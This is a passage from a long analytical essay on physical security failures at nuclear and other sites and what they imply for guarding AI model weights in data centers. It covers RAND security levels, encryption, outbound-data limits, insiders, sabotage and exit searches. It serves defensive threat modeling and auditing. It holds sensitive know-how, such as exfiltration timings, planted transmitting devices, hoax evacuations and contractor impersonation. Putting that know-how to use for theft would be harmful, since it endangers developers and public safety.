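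Retelling can simplify the causes further. Schneier's *Human and Technology Failures in Nuclear Facilities* quotes an account of the Y-12 break-in in which a guard was chatting instead of watching a working camera. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General describes an officer who checked the zone by camera but didn't notice the protesters. These may have been different guards, but the story of the careless guard is easier to remember and suggests a simpler remedy.

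Secrecy removes many of the details that would help decide between explanations. PG&E's published review states that all the equipment worked as designed, then immediately lists problems with it. One entry reads "The perimeter alarm system is", and the rest is missing, so readers can't tell how far Metcalf is an exception to the pattern of poor equipment. At Y-12, the response times are classified, so outsiders can't calculate whether guards would have reached the protesters in time had they noticed them sooner. There are good security reasons for withholding both details, but without them the third premise is hard to check.

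### Whether repairs would have changed the outcome

The Louvre theft best supports the third premise, because the police missed the thieves so narrowly that any of several small changes might have been enough to catch them. Y-12 also offers some support, because the broken feature would probably have exposed the protesters early if it had been working. Manda Bay is evidence against the premise, since investigators thought the attack would have succeeded even with all the planned defences in place. The 2013 shooting at Metcalf is also evidence against it, because the damage began too soon after the alarm for a better response to prevent it.

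Fixing one failure may achieve little if others remain. Suppose a site can stop an intruder only if its camera, operator and guards all perform correctly, and each fails half the time, independently of the others. The site would stop one intruder in eight. A perfect camera would raise that to one in four, so most intruders would still succeed. An inquiry could correctly list the camera as a cause and still give a misleading impression of how much fixing it would help.

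PG&E's experience between its two incidents at Metcalf suggests this too. After the 2013 shooting, it concentrated on physical improvements to the substation and left its written procedures for later. On 16 September 2014, about three weeks after the burglary, it published new procedures for responding to some alarms. The physical improvements may have deterred other intruders, but they were not enough to stop the burglars without someone to act on the alarms.

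### How a fault becomes normal

These failures keep coming back, even though managers may know about them from earlier inquiries. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed one explanation by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she expected to find that managers had knowingly broken rules, but the records showed that NASA had consistently followed its own decision process. She concluded that people had gradually come to accept a dangerous fault as normal, which she called the normalization of deviance.

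Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how this happened. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but the shuttle always came back. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one with less, so engineers seemed to have fixed the problem. Some damage looked like a freak event, and some happened so often that it seemed routine. Pressure to keep to the schedule left no time for a full study of a problem that the shuttle appeared to tolerate. Senior reviewers all knew about the erosion but relied on the engineers' assessments of how serious it was.

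The same thing happened with the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. NASA had made many changes after Challenger, but its new safety office lacked direct authority over safety work at the space centers. The centers' own safety offices got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. Later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again. Vaughan argues that blaming such relapses on forgetfulness overlooks the outside pressures that cause them. Such pressures would also help explain why old criticisms of NNSA kept recurring.

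Her account fits the broken detectors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa well. Every month without an intrusion seemed to confirm that watching a camera was good enough. It also fits Y-12, where a federal official told the U.S. Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General that cost considerations could mean equipment was never repaired and temporary measures became permanent.

The two shuttle accidents are not quite independent evidence for Vaughan's theory. She worked on the staff of the board that investigated Columbia and wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents, so the board was likely to notice the causes she had already described. She also points out that, in hindsight, people tend to overlook the mistakes that NASA's changes after Challenger prevented.

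### When extra guards make things worse

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards, the usual response to a security failure, could reduce security at nuclear sites. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out Sagan's three reasons. Each new guard might be working for the enemy. Guards may make less effort because they expect a colleague to deal with the problem, which Sagan calls social shirking. And people who feel better protected may take more risks.

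Sagan and Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher, later wrote in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear facilities in one database. But that figure does not show how the risk from guards changes as a site hires more of them.

Shirking is harder to measure. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard reduces effectiveness by a fixed proportion. For each assumption, the table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds if the guards act independently.

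| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15 percent each time | Lose 5 percent each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's assumption implies that a site should stop at two guards, while Bunn's milder one implies that each extra guard still helps, but by less than the one before. Bunn said no public data could settle which assumption is closer to the truth. He also gave reasons why extra guards might make their colleagues more effective. For example, some guards at American nuclear plants expected to be hopelessly outgunned and said they would probably run from an attack, so a larger force might give them a reason to stay.

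Ghaffarzadegan put Sagan's ideas into a computer simulation. When the simulated site hired more guards than it could supervise, security improved at first and then declined, because more of the guards were infiltrators. Shirking made the decline worse, but overconfidence alone did not cause one. The simulation helps check that the argument is consistent, but its inputs are assumptions, so it is not evidence about real guards. In a transcript from CISAC (2017), a Stanford research center, Sagan describes the exchange with Bunn as more theoretical and says both had realised how little good empirical work on insider threats existed.

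### Telling the two explanations apart

Vaughan and Sagan could both be right, but their accounts predict different things. On Vaughan's account, standards should slip gradually during quiet periods, even at a site with only one guard, and new staff should pick up bad habits from experienced staff. On Sagan's account, each guard should become less careful as soon as the site adds guards or alarms, without any long quiet period. Sagan's account also predicts that hiring more guards increases the risk of theft by one of them, which Vaughan's gives no particular reason to expect.

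The cases fit Vaughan somewhat better. Repairs at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa slowed over several years, and the plant did not add people to watch the gaps. Camp Bastion had empty towers, so its problem can hardly have been too many guards. The burglary at Metcalf fits Sagan better, because the remote operator and the guards on site may each have thought the other was dealing with the alarms. Either explanation could account for the officer at Y-12 who silenced an alarm without looking outside. But inquiries usually reconstruct years of history, which makes gradual decline easy to find. None of these inquiries measured whether guards worked less hard because they had colleagues.

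Unannounced drills could provide better evidence. A site could set off the same alarm on nights with one guard on duty and nights with three, and measure how long it takes someone to check. If Sagan is right, each guard should respond more slowly when three are on duty. If Vaughan is right, guards should get slower the longer it has been since the last drill or scare, regardless of how many are on duty. Bunn recommended collecting this kind of data from exercises, and wanted outsiders to design them because guard forces were unlikely to take the idea of shirking seriously.

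## How stealing data differs from stealing material

Drills can show how fast guards reach an intruder, but how fast they need to be depends on what the intruder came to do. After the Louvre theft, the museum could see that eight jewels were missing. A thief at an AI compute site would want to copy the model weights, which would leave the original in place and might leave no visible sign of the theft.

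### Uranium and weights as targets

Highly enriched uranium, the material in the Y-12 vault, makes a useful comparison because governments have guarded it for decades.

| | Highly enriched uranium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk | About 25 kilograms for a bomb | A drive that fits in a pocket |
| Detection at the exit | Detectors can pick up radiation and metal | A guard may find a drive but can't see what is on it |
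| Whether the owner can see the loss | Usually, by counting and weighing | Often not, because the original is still there |
| Recovery | Possible if police find it | Nobody can be sure that no other copy exists |
| What the thief needs to use it | A weapon design, specialists and a workshop | Computers able to run the model |

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. That much metal takes up about a litre and a half, and a strong person could carry it. The difference in bulk between uranium and data therefore probably matters less than how easily guards can detect each at the gate. A site can screen people for radiation and metal as they leave, but a guard who finds a drive can't tell whether it holds a model or personal photographs, so the site has to control the devices themselves.

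Staff at a uranium store can count and weigh the containers, so they will notice a missing one at the next inventory. Measurement errors may hide small thefts from a uranium processing plant for a while. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner has to rely on records of who read which files, and a skilled thief may be able to avoid or alter those records. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, states that most advanced hacking operations go on for years before anyone discovers them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reports that Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or years.

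Police who recover stolen uranium can weigh it to see whether any is missing, but if they recover a stolen drive, they can't tell how many copies the thief made. According to RAND, the weights of one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked by 2024 and could not be recalled. A newer model may overtake a stolen one within a year or so, while uranium-235 takes about 700 million years to lose half its atoms. But ageing reduces the owner's commercial loss more than the danger, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models appear.

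A uranium thief would still have to make a weapon, which is hard even for a government. According to RAND, someone who steals a model's weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which they might work out from the weights, and computers to run it. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of words. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and for that money someone with a stolen copy could have generated roughly 16 trillion tokens. In *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centers, the security strategist Lisa Thiergart said a thief can also remove the safety training developers add before release.

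### The size of a trillion parameters

Companies rarely publish the size of models they keep to themselves, but the French company Mistral says its open model, Large 4, has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Mistral put the weights online in October 2026 for anyone to download, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

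A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up one terabyte. Copying them at one gigabyte a second takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Developers also store parameters using more or less than one byte each, which changes the size and the copying time in proportion.

| Storage per parameter | Size | Copying at 1 gigabyte a second | Copying at 100 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
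| Half a byte | 0.5 terabytes | 8 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| One byte | 1 terabyte | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Two bytes | 2 terabytes | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours |

These are long times for a burglar, given that the Louvre thieves needed about four minutes after the alarm. In the interruption formula, copying counts as work the intruder still has to do, so it gives the guards time, as a locked door does. But a thief who takes a drive that already holds the weights skips this step, and the copying time doesn't help if no alarm sounds.

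IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size. Nobody can memorise a terabyte or read it out over the telephone, and moving that much data out of a building covertly is harder than moving a short file. This does set weights apart from some other secrets. Thiergart notes that a valuable training technique may come down to a few lines of code, and a later RAND report describes such know-how as scattered across documents, conversations and people's expertise. Size makes weights hard to memorise or send over a network, but it does much less to stop someone who can carry a drive out of the door.

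### What Security Level 5 means

How hard a theft would be depends on the site, and people in the field usually describe sites using the five security levels in the 2024 RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined each level by the attackers it could resist. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of physical measures |
|---|---|---|
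| 1 | Amateurs | Whatever the cloud provider's data center has |
| 2 | Most professionals looking for an easy target | Guards, and a log of visitors |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Frequent sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | More guards, and no devices near the machines |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone inside, and rigorous device inspections |

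Security Level 5 (SL5) is therefore meant for a site that a major power has made a top-priority target. RAND defines the lower levels by what a system can "likely" stop, but defines SL5 more cautiously, by what someone could plausibly claim it stops. It calls for eight independent layers of security at SL5, four at Level 4 and two at Level 3. In 2024 it said nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The experts mostly agreed on what Levels 1 and 2 should contain, but disagreed much more about Levels 4 and 5. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The scale is a rough tool for discussion, not an official standard. In July 2026, the US standards agency had only a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*.

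Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which wants AI companies to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. Her informal estimate in May 2025, now a year and a half old, was that most leading companies were finishing Level 2 and moving to Level 3. The group's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could afford to try a break-in as well as hacking.

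### The argument about break-ins

The case for worrying about a physical theft of weights has four premises:

1. Someone can easily carry a copy.
2. An intruder in the building can obtain a usable copy.
3. The owner may not notice the loss.
4. Nobody can undo it.

If all four are true, one short visit could do permanent harm. The guards would then have to stop the thief before he leaves, because catching him later may achieve little.

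A one-terabyte model is certainly easy to carry. Its theft almost certainly can't be undone, although the stolen model becomes less useful as it ages. The owner may be more likely to notice a break-in than hacking, because a burglar may leave a cut fence or an empty drive slot. But the owner might know that someone had been inside without knowing what they had copied, and would have to decide whether to treat the model as stolen.

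The weakest premise is that an intruder can obtain a usable copy of the data. Data centers have several defences against this, and the intruder might have to get past all of them.

### Encryption

A company can encrypt its stored weights and keep the key somewhere else, so that someone who steals only the drive can't read them. This defeats the simplest kind of burglary, provided that nobody has left an unencrypted copy within reach. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to move them into data centers.

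In practice a chip must decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so an unencrypted copy exists inside the machines whenever the model runs. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to hide that copy. Irregular, an AI security company, describes a protected area of the hardware where the model runs on unencrypted weights that nobody outside can see. The chip maker NVIDIA describes memory encryption that keeps the host computer from reading the weights in use. In its description, the keys are released only after a check confirms that the machine is running the expected software.

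These features may protect weights better from a hacked computer than from a person standing beside it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of commercial chips don't set out to resist physical attacks. In their draft, they call for chips that detect tampering and perhaps erase their secrets in response. They also warn that such features take years to develop, so a company can't add them after a scare.

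In November 2025, people argued publicly about how much physical access helps a thief. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, claimed there that a competent team with unlimited access to a cloud provider's machines and the support of the provider's executives could take the weights of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model. An Anthropic security official replied that the company's protections also covered cloud sites. Another participant, defending Anthropic's position, guessed that people who could log in to the same machines but weren't authorised to access the weights would find it quite difficult to steal them, though he said he was not confident.

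A commenter then defended the cloud providers, saying that Amazon had designed its hardware so that no employee, however senior, can reach customers' data, and that an outside security company had found no gaps in that claim. The commenter said Habryka was confusing being near a machine with having access to it. Habryka conceded that nobody could just walk up and take the weights, but said that people with unlimited access to hardware had a long history of defeating its protections. He also cited Anthropic's own whitepaper on confidential inference, which sets out principles for protecting a model while it runs. He took the whitepaper as a sign that existing data centers did not yet follow those principles, though a company may publish them for other reasons.

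Neither side offered a test that would settle the matter. Even if Habryka was right, a burglar who expects guards within minutes is in a much weaker position than his team, which had unlimited time and managers willing to look away.

### Many chips and many copies

A trillion-parameter model is generally too big for one chip, so companies divide it among several. Someone who copied the data from one chip out of 16 would have about 6 percent of the model, which is probably of little use alone. But the chips have to exchange data constantly and often sit in the same rack. Given enough time, an intruder who could defeat the protection on one chip could probably defeat it on the neighbouring chips too.

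Companies also run complete copies of a popular model in many buildings, and in this respect weights are much harder to guard than uranium. A thief who empties one of a government's 20 equal uranium stores gets a twentieth of its uranium, whereas stealing the weights from any one of a company's 20 sites gives the thief the whole model. If each site independently has a 1 percent chance of having its copy stolen in a year, the company has about an 18 percent chance of having its model stolen that year (1 minus 0.99 to the twentieth power). Even if the company secures 19 of the sites perfectly, it still faces the risk at the last one.

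### Locked ports and limits on outgoing data

Sites can disable the sockets on their machines, ban wireless equipment and restrict how software can read the weights. They can also limit how much data leaves. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that, however clever the attack. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, a terabyte would take about 116 days to get out. The same paper notes that ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so a site could set a tight limit and still send users their answers.

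Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists controls on outgoing data among its security measures, and requires two people to authorise certain actions. These measures were aimed at non-state attackers. Experts whom RAND consulted had a heated debate about limits on outgoing data, which some thought incredibly useful and others thought ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

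These limits may help against hackers, but they apply only to the network, so a thief can bypass them by carrying out a drive in a pocket. They may also give the guards more to do. Under the draft from Thiergart and colleagues, a company that wanted to send a whole model to another site would have to put it on encrypted drives. Couriers would then have a legitimate reason to carry weights out of the building, and guards would have to distinguish them from thieves posing as couriers.

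The draft would also make an intruder's work harder by requiring at least two authorised people to be present in the protected area at all times and everyone to enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Its alarm response times, 5 minutes if material is out in the open and 15 if it is locked away, come from American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. At one gigabyte a second, an intruder could copy 30 percent of a one-terabyte model in 5 minutes and 90 percent in 15, so the longer limit leaves very little margin.

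With these defences in place, a burglar with ten minutes and no help would probably leave a well-run site without a usable copy. The premise is more plausible for a specialist team, for anyone with inside help, and at a site where staff have been careless with spare copies. So it may well hold for the states that SL5 is meant to stop, though not for break-ins in general.

### RAND's design for a secure data center

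RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for a building that would meet Security Level 5. It covers only inference, which means running an already trained model. Inference is easier to secure than training, because training needs far more traffic between machines and frequent changes to the software.

The design divides the system strictly into parts, so that breaking into one does not give access to the others. Data diodes, which physically let data through in only one direction, connect some of the parts. A diode that carries questions in can't carry weights out, but the answers have to leave by another path, which needs its own controls. For the most important components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that each one meets its specification. They would also leave out every feature the site does not need, since each extra feature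 gives an attacker something else to try.

RAND says that such sites can be built now with proven technologies, although in 2024 it said that SL5 was out of reach. The two statements can be reconciled, because the earlier one covered AI companies' systems in general, including those connected to the internet. The new design gives up much of their convenience: it limits connections, uses fixed software and lets few people near the machines. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints rule out many other uses. It also urges interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence is based on the individual technologies rather than on attempts to break into a finished site.

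The design also protects only the copies of the weights inside it. The weights have to come from a training site, and a company may run the same model for ordinary customers elsewhere, so a thief would choose the least secure site. The design could greatly reduce the risk of theft for a model that exists only in such data centers and at an equally secure training site. It would barely reduce that risk for a model that also runs in dozens of ordinary data centers, though the government's own questions and answers would still be safer. Some of the people who wrote the 2024 report have since proposed a national effort to reach SL5 more widely, in an essay for IFP, a think tank.

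### Likelier thieves and other motives

A strong objection to worrying about break-ins is that a thief who can take model weights over a network, or bribe someone who already works with them, has little reason to break in. There seems to be no publicly known case of anyone breaking into a data center to steal a leading model. Both leaks that RAND mentions appear to have come from people with legitimate access. Thiergart's example of poor security was an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found neither data centers nor AI companies secure enough to keep weights from state attackers.

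Only seven of the 38 ways of stealing weights that RAND lists involve unauthorised physical access. This is weak evidence for the same conclusion, because the count doesn't measure how often each kind of attack is used. RAND's experts did generally agree, though, that insiders are a significant risk.

The objection is probably right about which thefts are most likely today, but it may weaken as network defences improve. A site with no outside connections and a tight limit on outgoing data leaves an attacker little choice but to go there or recruit someone who can. Physical security also addresses part of the insider threat, because a search at the exit or a rule against working alone applies to an employee with a drive just as it does to a burglar.

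Someone who gets into a data center may want to damage or tamper with the equipment instead of stealing data. Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy, and say that the building requirements depend on whether a company is also worried about sabotage. In her talk, Thiergart argued that a country that had caught up in AI would have less to gain from stealing a rival's model and more from sabotaging it. The report that TIME describes warned that China might delay the parts needed to repair a damaged site.

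Most defences against copying do little to stop a saboteur, who does not need the encryption key, a complete set of chips or a way to get a terabyte out of the building. Sabotage doesn't require a break-in either. IAPS warns that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before it is installed, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes sophisticated insiders among the threats to these sites. The risk of sabotage therefore gives guards another reason to keep people out, but it does not make a break-in any more likely.

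Tampering also makes it harder to know when a site is safe again. Someone who tampers with a machine can leave carrying nothing that an exit search would find. After an unexplained entry, the owner would have to inspect the equipment as well as the access records, even if no drives were missing.

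## Which failure patterns apply to AI compute sites

No government or company seems to have published an inquiry into an intrusion at an AI compute site in 2025 or 2026. There may have been little to investigate, and the owners may also not have been required to report intrusions. According to IAPS, most AI companies do not have to report security incidents, and OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

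We can therefore only infer whether the five patterns apply to these sites, partly from the inquiries and partly from how companies build and staff data centers.

### Thefts at building sites and on the road

The crimes that have reached the news mostly involve copper and hardware. Al Bawaba's *Thieves are targeting AI data center construction sites for copper* (2026) describes the trend in the United States. Five people entered a data center construction site in Sterling, Virginia, around midnight on 31 July 2026, according to Mark's blog post *100k worth of copper wire stolen from new data center* (2026). TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) covers thefts away from the sites, from trucks traveling from Silicon Valley to Southern California. Experts estimate that more than $100 million worth of AI data center components has been stolen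 since June 2026, according to Wilkins's *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (2026).

Thieves who want metal or chips to resell are a poor guide to how a foreign state would try to steal model weights. New chips hold no weights, so an owner whose chips are stolen loses only money. But the thefts show that strangers can get into unfinished sites and that outsiders know when valuable shipments are moving. Someone who can stop a truck to steal from it could also tamper with the load and send it on, so staff should inspect any late delivery that is blamed on an accident.

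### Alarms during construction

Construction is the main reason to expect staff at these sites to discount alarms. Companies often open a campus in stages because they are in a hurry. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025) describes live servers and guards right beside heavy construction. The paper comes from the Security Industry Association, a trade group for companies that sell security equipment, so it may exaggerate how badly data centers neglect security, but the overlap between construction and operation is easy to believe.

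During construction, diggers shake fence sensors, delivery drivers arrive at the wrong gate, and electricians prop doors open. If each person on a site went through an alarmed door six times a day, and one time in 200 the door stayed open long enough to set off an alarm, a finished building with 60 staff would have about two of these alarms a day. Adding 800 builders would raise that to about 26.

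A supervisor can switch off the alarms near where a crew is working during the day. That is reasonable if somebody switches them back on when the crew leaves, but the crew will know which stretch of fence nobody is watching.

Once the builders have gone, an AI compute site has some advantages over a military base. The machines are indoors, away from weather and animals, so sensors in the server hall should have few nuisance alarms apart from those that technicians cause. NIST says that hardware in AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. If there were one failure an hour and each needed a visit, technicians would open a cabinet nearly 9,000 times a year. But each visit should have a repair ticket, so software can check every cabinet opening against the tickets and alert the guards when there is no match. At Y-12, someone could have made a similar check on the hammering by phone,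 but nobody seems to have done so.

Dunton reports that some users of AI camera software have cut their nuisance alarms by as much as 90 percent. That would reduce 50 nuisance alarms a day to five, but if intrusions happened once every ten years, operators would still see many thousands of nuisance alarms for each real one. Dunton gives no figure for missed intruders, so it is hard to tell whether the software also made detection worse.

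An auditor could pick 50 alarms at random from the past month and ask for the picture the operator looked at or the name of the guard who went to check. If all 50 have one or the other, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the site has such evidence for at least 94 percent of its alarms. The sample should come from the alarm system, because a list from the guard company may leave some alarms out. Complete records don't show whether the operator would have noticed a person in the picture, so someone also needs to walk through a zone unannounced.

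### Security equipment that has never worked

At a new AI compute site, equipment that isn't working yet is a more likely problem than equipment that fails after years of use, as the detectors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa did. Dunton says that perimeter systems are sometimes not ready when a data center opens, so the owner relies on temporary measures. Some owners discover only after the warranty has expired that parts are missing or were installed incorrectly.

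Staff may not count unfinished equipment as broken, in which case it won't appear in the fault log and no repair deadline will apply. Suppose a company opens a new building every two months, and the fence sensors around each one are ready 30 days late. Each delay looks short, but for half the year at least one live building depends on a temporary measure.

Parts may also be slow to arrive. *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026) reports that 66 percent of respondents to a survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, had continuing supply-chain problems. That figure covers data center equipment in general, so it is only weak evidence about cameras and fence sensors.

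Data center operators have an advantage in repairs. They make money by keeping machines running, so they already have technicians on call, spare parts and a system for tracking faults. TEPCO's engineers were also used to dealing with broken equipment, but they never saw the security faults, which were in a separate log. So it matters a great deal whether operators put a broken camera in the same repair queue as a broken cooling pump, and what priority they give it.

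Unlike a nuclear plant, an AI company can delete the weights from a building with a broken fence and run the model elsewhere until the fence is fixed. It could therefore set a strict rule to keep valuable weights out of a building until its perimeter has passed a test, and to remove them if an important part of the perimeter stays broken for more than a few days.

The rule would be expensive to follow. Kleyman estimates that one eight-chip NVIDIA system costs roughly half a million dollars. A hall with 1,000 of them, written off over five years, loses about $270,000 in value each day it stands idle. Managers would therefore have a strong reason to fix a fence quickly, but they would also be strongly tempted to waive the rule. Moving less sensitive work into the hall would reduce the loss.

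To check repairs, an auditor could ask for a single list of all security equipment that is broken, switched off or unfinished, with the date each building went live. The auditor should ask the most questions about the oldest entries, then inspect a few devices in person that are not on the list.

### Small savings and split responsibility

According to Dunton, physical security usually gets 5 percent or less of a data center's construction budget, and sometimes less than 1 percent at the largest companies. These shares are not good evidence of neglect, because 1 percent of a $10 billion campus is still $100 million. Dunton also concedes that data centers cut security less often than other industries do, because the cuts can cause trouble with auditors.

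It is more worrying when subcontractors quietly substitute cheaper parts. A specification may run to more than 70 pages and name exact models, but the owner can't always see what subcontractors order, so a substitute may go unnoticed until it fails. The result could resemble Y-12's new alarm system, which met its budget but produced more false alarms.

There is also an economic argument that companies will spend too little on security. IAPS points out that a private firm bears only part of the harm from a breach, which can also hurt national security and competitors. This seems right but incomplete, since a company that spent billions on a model has a strong interest of its own in protecting it.

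The number of companies involved is a better reason to expect trouble. An AI developer may rent computers from a cloud provider, which leases the building from a landlord, who hires a guard company. If a camera in a shared corridor fails, a guard will probably notice first, but the developer has the most to lose. If each company passes on 80 percent of the serious faults it hears about, the developer learns of about half of them after three handovers.

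Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that owners mostly choose their own physical security, and that companies sharing a building also share responsibility when something goes wrong. Erich Sanchack, who runs a company that supplies guards and other services to data centers, told Bloomberg Government "We build the road" and said he did not control the vehicles on it. That division of labour is sensible for most customers, but if a thief walks out with a drive, both the guards and the people protecting the data have failed, and each may think the other should have stopped him.

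Split responsibility should leave fewer faults unfixed at a site that one company owns and occupies entirely. But that company may still hire builders and guards, and the problem arose at Y-12 with only two main contractors.

An auditor can test the arrangement with one camera by asking each company who notices when it fails, who pays for the repair, how soon it has to work again and who tells the developer. If the answers differ, nobody is really in charge of that camera. The contract should also let the developer see the original alarm records and test the guards unannounced. Otherwise the developer will depend on a contractor's assessment of itself, possibly as summarised by two other companies.

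### Protesters, copper thieves and people in hard hats

Opposition to data centers has become a security problem, although most opponents are harmless. By early August 2026, American police had arrested at least 37 people that year for protesting against data centers, and most of them had acted peacefully (Morales 2026, *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*). Gliha and Freeman (2026) describe arrests at public meetings and threats against local officials in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*. Some opponents may be dangerous. Bloomberg Government reports that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a data center.

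Local anger probably makes trespassing more common, though an arrest at a council meeting is weak evidence that anyone will trespass. Guards who have removed twenty protesters will expect the next intruder to be another one. They will usually be right, as British troops at Camp Bastion probably were when they took intruders for scrap-metal thieves. A noisy protest at the front gate can also draw guards away from the back, even if the protesters don't know that someone is using them as cover.

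Monitoring what opponents say online is unlikely to help much. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, describe a police document showing that officers scan social media for posts against AI data centers. This discourages lawful speech and adds nuisance alarms, since almost everyone who posts is harmless. Specific threats are worth following up, but a foreign agent planning to steal model weights has no reason to post about it.

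An intruder who looks like a technician is probably a bigger risk to the model weights than a protester. With hundreds of builders on a campus, nobody can know every face, so an intruder in a hard hat can blend in. In a shared data center, an attacker may even have a genuine badge and look like an ordinary tenant to the guard in the lobby. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same buildings, where an attacker could walk in and plant a spying device or alter the hardware.

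Kleyman recommends comparing badge records with computer logins. If someone enters a server hall at night with no matching login or repair ticket, a guard should go and ask why. He also suggests exercises in which someone impersonates a contractor. A site could send an unfamiliar colleague into the live hall in a hard hat, without a badge, and time how long it takes for someone to challenge them. One successful test proves little, because even if staff challenge all of the first five testers, the true rate of challenges could be as low as 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

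After a copper theft, the most useful question is whether the thief's route also led to a building in operation. If so, the site has the same problem Camp Bastion had with its fence, even if the theft was minor.

### Guards who have to wait for the police

A private guard at a data center can lock a door or follow an intruder at a distance, but will often have to leave armed or determined intruders to the police. There may also be fewer guards in future. Dunton says a main reason operators buy new security technology is to rely less on guards at the site and more on remote control rooms and robots. A remote operator may spot an intruder sooner than a patrol would, but can't physically stop one.

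How much this matters depends on what the intruder wants. Suppose he needs five minutes from the first alarm to reach the servers and another five to get out. Suppose also that guards reach the hall four minutes after the alarm, and the police after ten.

| Intruder's aim | Time until it is done | Guards, 4 minutes | Police, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage machines | 5 minutes | In time | Too late |
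| Plant a device, which takes 2 minutes | 7 minutes | In time | Too late |
| Remove a drive in 2 minutes and leave | 12 minutes | In time | In time, by 2 minutes |
| Copy a terabyte in 17 minutes and leave | 27 minutes | In time | In time |

Police who are fast enough to catch a thief leaving with a drive may be much too late to stop a saboteur. Responders therefore need to reach the machines before a saboteur does, and the gate before a thief leaves. If the operator takes three extra minutes to assess the alarm, even the thief gets away.

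A planted device can also transmit model weights after the intruder is caught. If it can access unencrypted weights and has a radio that sends 100 megabits a second, it can send a terabyte in about 22 hours. The police might arrest the intruder at the fence, find nothing stolen on him, and think they had prevented a theft. Searching the hall for unknown radio signals that same day would have a fair chance of finding the device before it finishes transmitting.

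An evacuation can weaken exit searches. In November 2026, someone called in a shooting threat against a data center in Georgia, and managers partly evacuated the campus while police investigated, according to WSB-TV's *Shooting threat called in at Georgia data center facility* (2026). The managers were surely right to evacuate, but few guards would search people who are running from a possible gunman, so a hoax call could help an employee carry a drive out. One remedy is to gather people inside the outer fence, when that is safe, and search them before they go home. During the evacuation, an operator elsewhere can watch the server hall by camera.

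Kroll's *Data Center Security* argues that when programmes for handling threats fail, someone has usually noticed something, but the information stayed scattered, or nobody knew when to act or whose job it was. Kroll sells advice on handling threats, but its description fits the Louvre theft well.

A site can test its response by setting off a real alarm at three in the morning and timing the arrival of the first person who could stop an intruder. Dunton also recommends arranging access with the police in advance and practising with them. This is especially important on a large campus, where officers who reach the right address may still be a long way from the right building.

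### Searching for something the size of a fingernail

Exit checks at an AI compute site have to detect very small objects. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. Such cards are fairly slow. Filling one at 100 megabytes a second takes almost three hours, so a burglar would probably take a drive instead, but an employee on a night shift might have time to fill a card.

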